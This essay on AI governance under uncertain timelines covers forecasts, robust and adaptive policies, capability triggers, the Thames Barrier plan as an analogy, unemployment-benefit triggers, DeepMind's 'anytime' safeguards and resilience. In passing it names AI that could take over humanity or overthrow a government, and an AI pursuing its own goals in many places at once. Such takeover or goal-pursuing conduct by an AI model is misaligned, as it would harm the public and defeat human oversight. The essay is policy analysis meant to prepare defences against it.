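# AI governance and safety measures that work across timeline scenarios

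## Acting on AI without knowing when it will arrive

AI governance is the attempt to steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. Its tools are laws, company policies, technical standards and treaties. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist today, and nobody knows when those systems will arrive. The date affects which policies are useful. A law that takes effect in 2035 comes too late for a system that appears in 2028, while an emergency measure adopted in 2026 may have lost its support or done harm long before a system that appears in 2050. Some researchers and officials therefore look for policies that would work in both cases. Their methods come largely from older fields such as flood defence and military planning, where people also have to spend money before they know what they are preparing for.

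### How far the estimates spread

In this debate, a timeline is an estimate of when transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, will arrive. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives examples of the threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord sets the threshold this high because plans that mature after it is crossed will probably meet severe disruption, which makes this the date planners need.

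Ord's own estimate is a probability distribution with a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. Most published distributions have a similar shape, with an early peak and a tail that stretches over decades, so a single year describes them badly. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided this distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On those numbers, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for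 the wrong one.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software. In August, the AI Futures Project published a simple model that shows how to arrive at such a date. The model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a constant interval, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median inputs were *u* = 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and *u* = 20 for an automated coder. With these inputs, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, after a correction for one unusually strong AI model, suggested a doubling time closer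 to 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to 15 months.

The largest revision came in November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the team's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The figures assume that nobody deliberately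 slows progress, so a policy that slowed AI development would push these dates back.

People who have seen the same evidence still give different forecasts. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that without any slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, as he writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has long held one of the later timelines in the field. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about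 a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Larger panels put the date later still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it coming before 2039 and a 25% chance of it coming after 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting events, said 2047. The survey came before the fast progress of the summer, and AI nearly reached one of its short-range forecasts within weeks. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks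 that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

That miss fits a longer record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to discount the later dates somewhat, but a weaker one than it looks, because a forecaster who was wrong about software tasks in 2026 could still be right about how long AI with those skills will take to transform an economy.

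Some of the spread in forecasts arises because people are forecasting different events. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen that people refer to by the same word, including the appearance of a capability, its effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two such milestones can be decades apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But they also report that substantial disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

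### Deep uncertainty and regret

This predicament is usually called deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, defines it as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the values at stake.

AI meets all of these conditions. People disagree about the model, starting with the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts in every field. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more milestone of AI research. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that many people with long timelines dispute exactly this step, because progress may then depend on things such as data from other fields. Tadepalli adds that METR's estimate has no bearing on the step because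 it concerns only AI research. People also disagree about probabilities, and Erdil's and Kokotajlo's figures for the years before 2029 differ by a factor of two or more. Values differ even where forecasts do not. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently and so choose different policies.

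The usual way to use a forecast is to predict, then act. An official who accepts Ord's median of 2038 might have a law ready by 2035 that is well suited to that future. Analysts can instead start with the law and ask what it would achieve if transformative AI came in 2028, 2038 or 2060, with fast or slow progress, and with or without a rival state that ignores the law. They look for futures in which the law fails, revise it to fail in fewer of them, and test it again. They hope to end up with a robust policy, which does acceptably well in many plausible futures though it may not be the best in any of them.

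To compare policies in this way they need a measure that works across futures, and a common one is regret: the gap, in a given future, between what a policy achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved there. On an invented scale of net benefit:

- AI arrives early: the policy achieves 6, the best available policy 10, so the regret is 4.
- AI arrives late: the policy achieves 7, the best available policy 8, so the regret is 1.

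A rival policy designed for early arrival might score 10 if AI arrives early and 1 if it arrives late, for regrets of 0 and 7. Whether the first result makes up for the second depends on the decision rule, and only some decision rules require probabilities.

Advocates of planning under uncertainty disagree about whether to use probabilities at all. Ord wants planners to reason from a broad probability distribution, for instance by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants, since the world would be least prepared for it. Sarma and colleagues would rather planners stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for any scenario that is plausible, consequential and poorly covered, as defence planners do for an attack they think unlikely. The events of November give some reason to distrust exact numbers, since a carefully built model had assigned a probability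 of under 4% to what its makers now believe is happening. Still, a planner with a limited budget cannot prepare for every plausible scenario, and funding one before another implicitly gives it more weight.

Both camps agree that we shouldn't wait for better information. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are under way, when only the crudest responses remain. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival might allow, and any plan that relies entirely on a 2027 arrival and has no fallback. He knows of no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well, which suggests that a robust policy may not be able to cover the earliest arrivals unless it also buys time.

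### Three designs

The simplest design is the no-regret measure, which its advocates hold to be worth its cost in every future they have considered. Public funding for independent tests of AI models is a typical candidate, because the results would be useful in both 2028 and 2045. The name is a little misleading, since a no-regret measure can still leave some regret if a better option was available. In the example above, the first policy has a positive net benefit in both futures, but in each one another option would have been better. A measure may also qualify only because nobody thought of a future in which it does harm.

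An adaptive policy divides the work into stages. Its designers take the cheap early steps at once, prepare the expensive later ones, and choose an indicator to watch and the reading that will trigger the next step. London's plan against tidal flooding uses sea level as an indicator. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reassess their assumptions when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. With such a plan, planners can be wrong about the date and still act on time, provided that the trigger leaves them enough time to respond.

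The same idea can be applied in binding rules, through duties that depend on what a model can do. A company might promise that if one of its models can give a beginner serious help in making a biological weapon, it will have specified safeguards in place before work on the model continues. Such promises are called if-then commitments, and a legislature can write similar duties into law. A planner who monitors sea levels can use judgment when the readings are ambiguous, but a company that faces a fine is entitled to legal certainty, meaning it can tell in advance, from the text, whether the rule applies to it and what the rule requires. Capabilities are hard to describe that precisely, and lawmakers have often used something easier to measure.

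### Five kinds of index

They use an index, the quantity that determines when a duty applies. Each of the five common kinds removes some of the guesswork from a policy, but not all of it.

| Index | Example | What someone still has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The European Union's duties on makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. | Whether the danger will come before the date or long after it |
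| The size of a model | Under the same EU law a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, unless its maker can show otherwise, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. | Whether the largest models will be the dangerous ones |
| A capability | Planners revise their long-timeline assumptions once AI completes multiweek software projects unaided, as Sarma and colleagues propose. | Whether tests will reveal the capability soon enough |
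| An event | In 2025 the European Commission proposed to start its rules for high-risk AI a set period after it had confirmed that supporting standards were available. | Whether the event will happen, and how long it will take |
| An observed effect | Governments adjust workforce policy as labour displacement shows up in the market, another suggestion of Sarma and colleagues. | Whether the first harm leaves time to prevent a larger one |

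An observed effect is the surest evidence of the five, but it comes last. That delay may be tolerable for unemployment, which builds up over months and which governments can partly remedy. An observed effect would be a poor indicator for a danger whose first instance is a catastrophe.

### The forecasts that remain

A policy with no date in it usually still depends on a forecast. The forecast most often left unstated is how fast capability will grow near the level that triggers the policy. Suppose a regulator sets the trigger at half the level of capability it regards as dangerous. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. If the dangerous capability grew at that pace, the regulator would have four months between the trigger and the danger. If growth then sped up to a doubling every two months, it would have only two months.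 The regulator therefore needs to know how fast capability will grow after the trigger, even though it does not need to know whether this will happen in 2027 or 2037.

Those months help only if the response is ready within them. Lead time, the time between a trigger and a working response, may include drafting detailed rules, hiring inspectors and building secure facilities, and governments seldom do any of these in four months. Sarma and colleagues concede that events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend if artificial general intelligence arrives within one to four years, as some forecasters expect. Growth and lead time have to be judged together, because an institution that responds faster can cope with somewhat faster growth.

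Someone must also judge whether the index tracks the danger, because a prompt response to the wrong signal doesn't help. Capability tests lose their value quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and test questions leak into training data. An index can also mislead by tracking the wrong capability. If Tadepalli is right that faster AI research need not bring equal progress in other fields, a trigger tied to automated AI research could go off years before AI is dangerous in those fields. The same trigger would give only months of warning if the AI Futures Project is right.

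The choice of measures can also depend on how likely each timeline is. Ord estimates about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, and concludes that a project that takes five years to produce benefits, such as a book, keeps about 80% of its expected value. Someone who put the chance at 60% would calculate that the project keeps only 40%, and might reasonably choose a quicker one. The probability matters little for measures that require little sacrifice, because they are worth having at either figure. For measures that require a large sacrifice, such as a halt to development that forgoes real benefits, the probability of early arrival can determine whether they are worthwhile, and their supporters may rely on an estimate of it without naming a year.

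## Flood defence on the Thames: a plan tied to sea level instead of dates

The best-known policy built around a trigger protects London from the North Sea. When a storm threatens to drive a dangerously high tide up the Thames, operators close the steel gates of the Thames Barrier at Woolwich, in east London. Pressure for a barrier grew after a catastrophic flood in 1953, and the barrier opened in 1984 and was expected to last until 2030. Its designers relied on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. Those assumptions later came into doubt, and a major change to the defences would take 20 to 30 years, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024). The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, therefore spent most of the 2000s on a strategy for the whole century. It published the strategy, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, in 2012.

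The planners faced deep uncertainty because they had to act before anyone could know how high the water would be in 2100.

### Several routes through the century

PreventionWeb reported that research for the project put the likely rise in sea level over the next century at between 20 and 90 centimetres. The planners used 90 centimetres as their central case. Because climate models represented the loss of ice sheets poorly, they added a worst case in which the highest storm tides would rise by 4.2 metres by 2100. They later lowered that figure to 2.7 metres after new modelling and evidence from the distant past. They used the worst case to find out where each option would fail, without estimating how likely it was.

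The planners then arranged the possible measures into four pathways. One begins with higher walls around the estuary once the water has risen by 20 to 30 centimetres. At 60 to 70 centimetres, operators would start to rotate the barrier's gates further than they do now, so that the gates hold back more water. At 80 to 90 centimetres, engineers would rebuild parts of the barrier. This pathway copes with a rise of about 2.3 metres. The original worst case would have required a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. The four pathways do not diverge until the rise exceeds 50 centimetres, and even then switching between them costs little, so the planners could start work without knowing how far the water would rise.

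The options have changed since 2012. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven. Four of them have very similar balances of costs and benefits: upgrading the present barrier, upgrading it and storing floodwater on nearby marshes, and building a new barrier at either of two sites downstream. On current projections, the agency cannot yet justify a barrier with locks and a second set of gates, but it expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

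Delay has a drawback even when it is the right choice. Until the agency chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for all of them, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. The two areas where a new barrier might be built cover 4 and 7 square kilometres.

### Fixed heights and movable deadlines

The agency has fixed the height that each wall must reach in each phase, and it calculates the plan's many deadlines from the latest sea level projections. If the sea rises faster, the deadlines become earlier and the heights stay the same.

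*Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review by the Environment Agency, sets out ten indicators that the agency tracks to know when to move a deadline. Several are physical, such as sea level, extreme water levels, river flows and erosion. Others cover the condition of the defences, the operation of the barrier, the people and property at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, reviews take place every five years and a full update of the plan every ten.

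The 2021 review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The agency chose to plan for the highest scenario in the official British projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. That choice is cautious, since a study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, described in Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around British coasts by 2100.

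The first full update followed in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists two large changes:

- The deadline for higher walls upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050. The 2021 review had anticipated an earlier date because the agency had adopted a higher projection and had also raised its estimate of the starting level of ordinary high tides.
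- The deadline for a decision on the barrier's future moved from 2050 to 2040, although the date by which the chosen option must be working stayed at 2070.

The second change was to the lead time, which the agency raised from 20 years to 30 after concluding that planning and approval would take longer than it had assumed. A trigger can therefore be wrong even when the forecast of the danger is right, because it also depends on an estimate of how long the response will take.

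A decision in 2040 may still be too late. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. If those replacement dates are right and construction takes the full 30 years, work would need to begin between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 could deliver the new barrier ten to twenty years late. The agency has said publicly only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

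The officials' reason was wear on the barrier. The agency wants to close the gates no more than 50 times a year on average, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, and the newspaper reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. The number of closures is much harder to interpret than a tide gauge reading. There were 50 closures in the year to mid-2014, but only two other years up to mid-2020 had more than ten, and the 2021 review found no statistically significant increase. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that projects the average by simulating many possible sequences of tides, storms and forecasting errors. Because a single bad year is weak evidence of a trend, the agency used the tool's results when it set deadlines.

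### How to build a plan of this kind

Dutch water managers have a similar problem, and researchers there turned the approach into a general procedure. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined two earlier methods, one for mapping sequences of measures and one for protecting a plan against surprises. They tried the combination on the lower Rhine, with a focus on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. The procedure has eight steps before anyone acts:

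1. Describe the system, the main uncertainties and what would count as success. For the Rhine, success meant no floods for 100 years, water shortages no more often than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature.
2. Work out what would happen under different scenarios if nobody changed policy. The Dutch scenarios ran from 35 to 85 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, and from a population of 12 million to one of 24 million.
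3. Collect possible measures, such as higher dikes, larger pumps or crops that tolerate drought.
4. Estimate when each measure would stop meeting the objectives. Haasnoot and colleagues call the condition at which this happens an adaptation tipping point, and the date at which it arrives, which differs between scenarios, the measure's sell-by date.
5. Join the measures into pathways, in which a new measure takes over once the previous one can no longer meet the objectives. The result looks like a metro map, with several lines to the same destination and stations where planners can change.
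6. Choose two to four preferred pathways that suit people with different priorities.
7. Prepare for surprises. Planners decide which information to track (the signposts), which values of it will set off a further measure (the triggers), and what that measure will be.
8. Write the plan, which separates what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait.

After that, the authorities carry out the first measures, start monitoring and hold the rest until a trigger fires.

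In the Dutch example, existing policy would probably be enough for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add another ten. Haasnoot and colleagues regard a rough date as good enough at this stage. The map is more useful for showing which early choices rule out later ones. For example, if the government protected the land around the IJsselmeer with large pumps and kept the lake at its present level, it could no longer raise the lake to store extra fresh water, a loss that a planner who looked only at flooding would miss.

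The evidence that such plans work is still thin, and London has not yet made the largest decision in its plan. Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions and offer the Rhine case as a first, tentative test. They also cite an older warning that watching one plan over time cannot prove a planning method without a competing plan for comparison.

### Where to put the trigger

Step seven requires a trigger value for the indicator, and a diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames, shows how to find it. Planners mark the level at which the present defences stop being good enough, project when the indicator will reach it, and count back the time they need for planning and construction. The trigger is the indicator's projected value at that earlier date. The projection might be too low, so they then choose an earlier decision point to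 allow for faster change.

Even this plan depends on a forecast of how fast the sea will rise. If a quantity rises by the same amount each year, its trigger should be set below the dangerous level by that amount multiplied by the lead time. With a lead time of 30 years, the trigger is about 11 centimetres below the dangerous level if the sea rises 3.6 millimetres a year, and about 31 centimetres below if it rises roughly 10.5 millimetres a year, the average rate in the agency's chosen projection. A planner who set the trigger for the slower rate but faced the faster one would have about ten years of warning instead of 30.

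AI capabilities have tended to grow by doubling, which makes the trigger far more sensitive to speed. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, the response takes *L* months, and danger begins at level *D*. If the trigger is *T*, then after *L* months the measure has doubled *L/d* times and stands at *T* × 2^(*L/d*). The response is ready just in time if this equals *D*, so

*T* = *D* / 2^(*L/d*).

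If the lead time is 18 months and the measured quantity doubles every seven months, it will double about 2.6 times between the trigger and the danger, so the trigger should be set at about one sixth of the dangerous level. If the quantity doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times, and the trigger should be set at about one twenty-third. The table gives the fraction for other lead times and doubling times. All the inputs are illustrative.

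| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/1.8 | 1/2.8 | 1/8 |
| 18 months | 1/6 | 1/23 | 1/512 |
| 36 months | 1/35 | 1/512 | 1/262,144 |

The four-month column matches Kokotajlo's April estimate for software tasks. Suppose a government decided that AI would become dangerous once it could reliably complete projects that take a person a working month, or about 160 hours. If the government needed 18 months of lead time, it would have to act when AI could complete tasks of about 27 hours, assuming a doubling time of seven months, or about seven hours, assuming four months. Seven hours is little more than one doubling above METR's spring measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes.

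If the government set its trigger on the assumption that capability doubles every seven months, and it actually doubled every four, the government would get about ten months of warning instead of the 18 it needed. By the time its response was ready, capability would be almost four times the dangerous level. The opposite mistake would set off the response more than a year early and burden people with restrictions on systems that were still harmless.

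### What carries over to AI

The Thames plan ties its responses to water levels instead of dates, and a similar approach would suit AI well. A government can decide today which safeguards it would require at a given capability, and use measurements to decide when they apply. It can also prepare early. The Environment Agency secures land before it knows where it will build, and a government could similarly draft rules, hire inspectors and build test facilities before it needs them. If capability doubled every four months and this preparation cut the lead time from 18 months to six, the trigger would rise from one twenty-third of the dangerous level to about one third. A later trigger is also easier to defend politically, since it catches fewer harmless systems.

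The Thames timetable does not carry over to AI. The Environment Agency promised its updated plan for 2022 and published it in April 2023. It scheduled the next monitoring review for 2025, and the plan's home page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), records that a summary appeared in August 2026. Such delays hardly matter when the sea rises by a few millimetres a year, but an AI capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time.

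Sea level rise is accelerating because the planet is warming, not because of the rise that has already happened. The main exception is the possible collapse of ice sheets, where loss can feed on itself. AI, however, can speed up the research that produces better AI, so the doubling time may shrink during the lead time. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, an 18-month lead time would contain about 5.7 doublings, and the trigger would have to drop from one twenty-third to about one fiftieth.

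Measurements of AI also move in jumps because developers release models one at a time, whereas sea level rises gradually. The longest task in METR's measurements roughly doubled within the two months of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. If a new model scores twice the trigger level, planners have already lost one doubling time of warning. A company that faces restrictions may also prefer a low score, while nobody has a motive to understate the water level at Southend.

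The greatest difference is that engineers can survey a wall and calculate the height of water that would overtop it, while no comparable survey exists for finding the dangerous level of AI capability. The 160 hours in the example above were an assumption. If experts disagreed about the dangerous level by a factor of ten, their triggers would be about 3.3 doublings apart, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time. An error of that size would use up most of an 18-month lead time.

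## Investments said to pay off on any timeline: the RAND list

A government that cannot tell which level of AI capability is dangerous can still pay for things it would want at any level, such as staff who understand the technology. Sarma and colleagues drew up a list of such investments in their RAND study of forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

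They sort policies by how much each one depends on the date. Robust investments are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods quite unlike today's. For a government they name four:

- deep technical expertise
- a first-rate ability to evaluate AI systems
- ways to track trends in capability
- forums for international coordination

Other strategies make sense only if a particular forecast is right, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is some way off. Sarma and colleagues do not reject such strategies, but they want officials to state openly which forecast they are assuming and reconsider it as evidence comes in.

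All four robust investments build institutions, and none depends on one technical design. An office that tests language models in 2027 could learn to test whatever replaces them. Although the study places little trust in forecasts, it also recommends spending more on forecasting, because better indicators would help officials notice when an assumption has failed, even if nobody can predict the timeline.

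### Different signals for different policies

For policies that must wait for evidence, Sarma and colleagues recommend a different kind of evidence in each field. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. Government testers therefore need to examine models before release, which requires secure arrangements and the companies' trust. The testers also need to consider context, because a new hacking ability matters less if it helps defenders as much as attackers.

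Governments should keep supporting research, training and computing infrastructure regardless of AI timeline forecasts. Research programmes take years to mature, and a government that started and stopped them with each new forecast would waste money and fall behind steadier rivals.

Labour policy can wait for observed effects, such as lost jobs, falling wages or a jump in productivity, only if the disruption takes years. If AI automated a wide range of office work quickly, retraining might fail because there would be too few new jobs to retrain for. However slow the disruption, a government can postpone payments to workers but has to start building the system for making them early, because legislators and administrators need years to find money for larger unemployment benefits, expand retraining and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

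### An economic trigger already in law

Sarma and colleagues doubt that officials can choose good thresholds in advance, so they do not want their indicators to set off responses automatically. American unemployment insurance has used automatic triggers for decades. Most states pay an unemployed worker for up to 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits programme, created by a 1970 law, adds weeks when unemployment in the state is high. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) lists the trigger values, which use two measures of unemployment. The insured unemployment rate is based on claims for benefits, while the total unemployment rate also includes unemployed people who claim nothing.

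| Who applies it | Condition, measured over 13 weeks | Extra weeks, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | Insured rate of at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| States that choose it | Insured rate of at least 6% | 13 |
| States that choose it | Total rate of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of its level in the same weeks of either of the previous two years | 13 |
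| The same states | Total rate of at least 8%, with the same 110% condition | 20 |

The programme responded quickly to the pandemic. On 3 May 2020 the Department of Labor announced extra weeks for Minnesota, where the insured rate had passed 5%, and all but one of the other states also reached a trigger that year. But according to *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*, the extra weeks ended while long-term unemployment was still elevated, which defeats the purpose of such a programme. One weakness is that the insured rate falls when people use up their regular benefits, as well as when they find work. Once a state drops below its trigger, all payments stop at once, even for people who have weeks left.

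The comparison with earlier years would cause more trouble if AI reduced the demand for labour permanently. Suppose a state's insured rate jumps from 2% to 5.5% and stays there. The rate is 275% of the average for the previous two years in the first year, 147% in the second and 100% in the third, so the compulsory trigger switches off although nobody has gone back to work. A slow rise might never set it off. If the insured rate grew by a tenth each year, it would always be about 115% of the two-year average. The optional 6% trigger has no such comparison, so it would turn on during the slow rise once the rate reached 6% and stay on while the rate remained there, but it would not help the state stuck at 5.5%. The 1970 design works best if unemployment rises fast and then falls, as it does in a recession.

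The AI company Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) similarly distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for labour. The company criticises the Extended Benefits triggers because they can act late and unevenly, and suggests an automatic extension that is uniform across states. Its broader plan ties policy to the national unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would fund retraining and insure workers against a fall in wages. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and might regulate how fast firms displace workers. A third level covers unprecedented unemployment.

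Even this plan has parts that cannot wait for a trigger. Anthropic wants the government to improve its labour statistics and benefit systems in any scenario. It also wants people to have investment accounts before any disruption is visible, because the accounts need years to grow. Other measures could become harmful, such as tying income more closely to employment, which helps in a temporary shock but might be counterproductive if jobs disappeared for good.

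In April, OpenAI proposed that unemployment payments and wage insurance rise automatically once measures of displacement by AI reach preset levels, and phase out as conditions stabilise, according to The Next Web (2026). A gradual phase-out would avoid the sudden stop that occurs under Extended Benefits. But someone would have to establish that AI caused the job losses, which isn't necessary when the trigger is the unemployment rate. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* raises a related worry about OpenAI's plan to help workers in particular industries, comparing it to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme with restrictive eligibility rules. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, object to the whole approach because they think such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people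 idle.

So far, neither kind of trigger would have had much to respond to. No state has paid Extended Benefits since April 2022. Fortune (2026) reported that American unemployment was 4.2% in June, and that the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei a possible future. A government that relied on the unemployment rate would take no emergency measures yet, and whether that is prudent depends on how quickly the rate could rise.

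### Safeguards for use at short notice

AI companies also have to choose between work that pays off soon and work that takes years. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define powerful AI as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are very unsure when it will arrive, but find it plausible by 2030. So they want an "anytime" approach, made up of safeguards that a developer could apply quickly whenever they became necessary.

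In practice this favours techniques that fit the way companies already build and run AI. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict its most dangerous abilities to vetted users, and limit how many employees can reach the files a thief would need to copy it. Shah and colleagues accept that these quicker methods are imperfect. They left out some slower research that might give stronger guarantees because they could not be sure it would be ready in time. A policy for uncertain timelines therefore also has to fund that slower research, which might be worth more if there turned out to be decades to use it.

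The plan relies on two forecasts, though it gives no date for powerful AI. One is that powerful AI will come from present methods, in which developers use ever more computation and data to train systems that learn and search. If those methods stall, much of the safety work would become irrelevant, but so would most of the danger. If a different method replaces them, Shah and colleagues would have to fundamentally rethink their approach, because many of their plans would no longer fit.

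Shah and colleagues also assume that capability will not leap far ahead without a comparable increase in computation or research effort. This assumption is about inputs, not calendar time, so it could hold even if AI speeds up its own development. Staff would have less time to react in that case, and Shah and colleagues expect to hand more of the safety work to AI. They still suggest predicting when a model will reach a danger threshold to decide when to prepare its safeguards.

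The institutions on RAND's list take a long time to build but should outlast a change of method, whereas the anytime safeguards are quick to apply but may not survive such a change.

### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a very different future. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects spread slowly through the economy, and they think that estimates of the probability of catastrophe have no sound basis. They want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Officials would act before any harm occurs, aiming to limit the damage from many kinds of harm instead of predicting one.

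Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), gives examples. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. They could protect against cyberattacks by paying for security testing at hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and that anyone can download them. On balance the tools helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, and recall that 15-year-olds could once take down leading commercial websites.

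Narayanan and Kapoor call three groups of resilience policies "no regret". These policies overlap considerably with RAND's list and include technical expertise in government, international cooperation, early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor put promoting open AI models in a separate group because it might make a superintelligence harder to control.

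Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI accept much of their programme. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls their view of AI as a mere tool deeply wrong, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, since defenders must keep pace with attackers. Agreement between people who expect very different futures is fairly good evidence that a measure is robust, but weaker evidence that anyone will carry it out. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor could find no concrete federal action even on points where both camps agree, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame the number of bodies that would have to cooperate and the many opportunities to block a decision. It is easier for the president to restrict AI companies with a single order.

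Resilience also depends on a forecast of the kind of harm to expect. Screening works against a terrorist who has to buy materials from a supplier, but an equivalent checkpoint is harder to identify for an AI system that pursues its own goals in many places at once. Measures that help a society recover are also useful only if it survives the initial shock.

### The costs of preparing too little and too much

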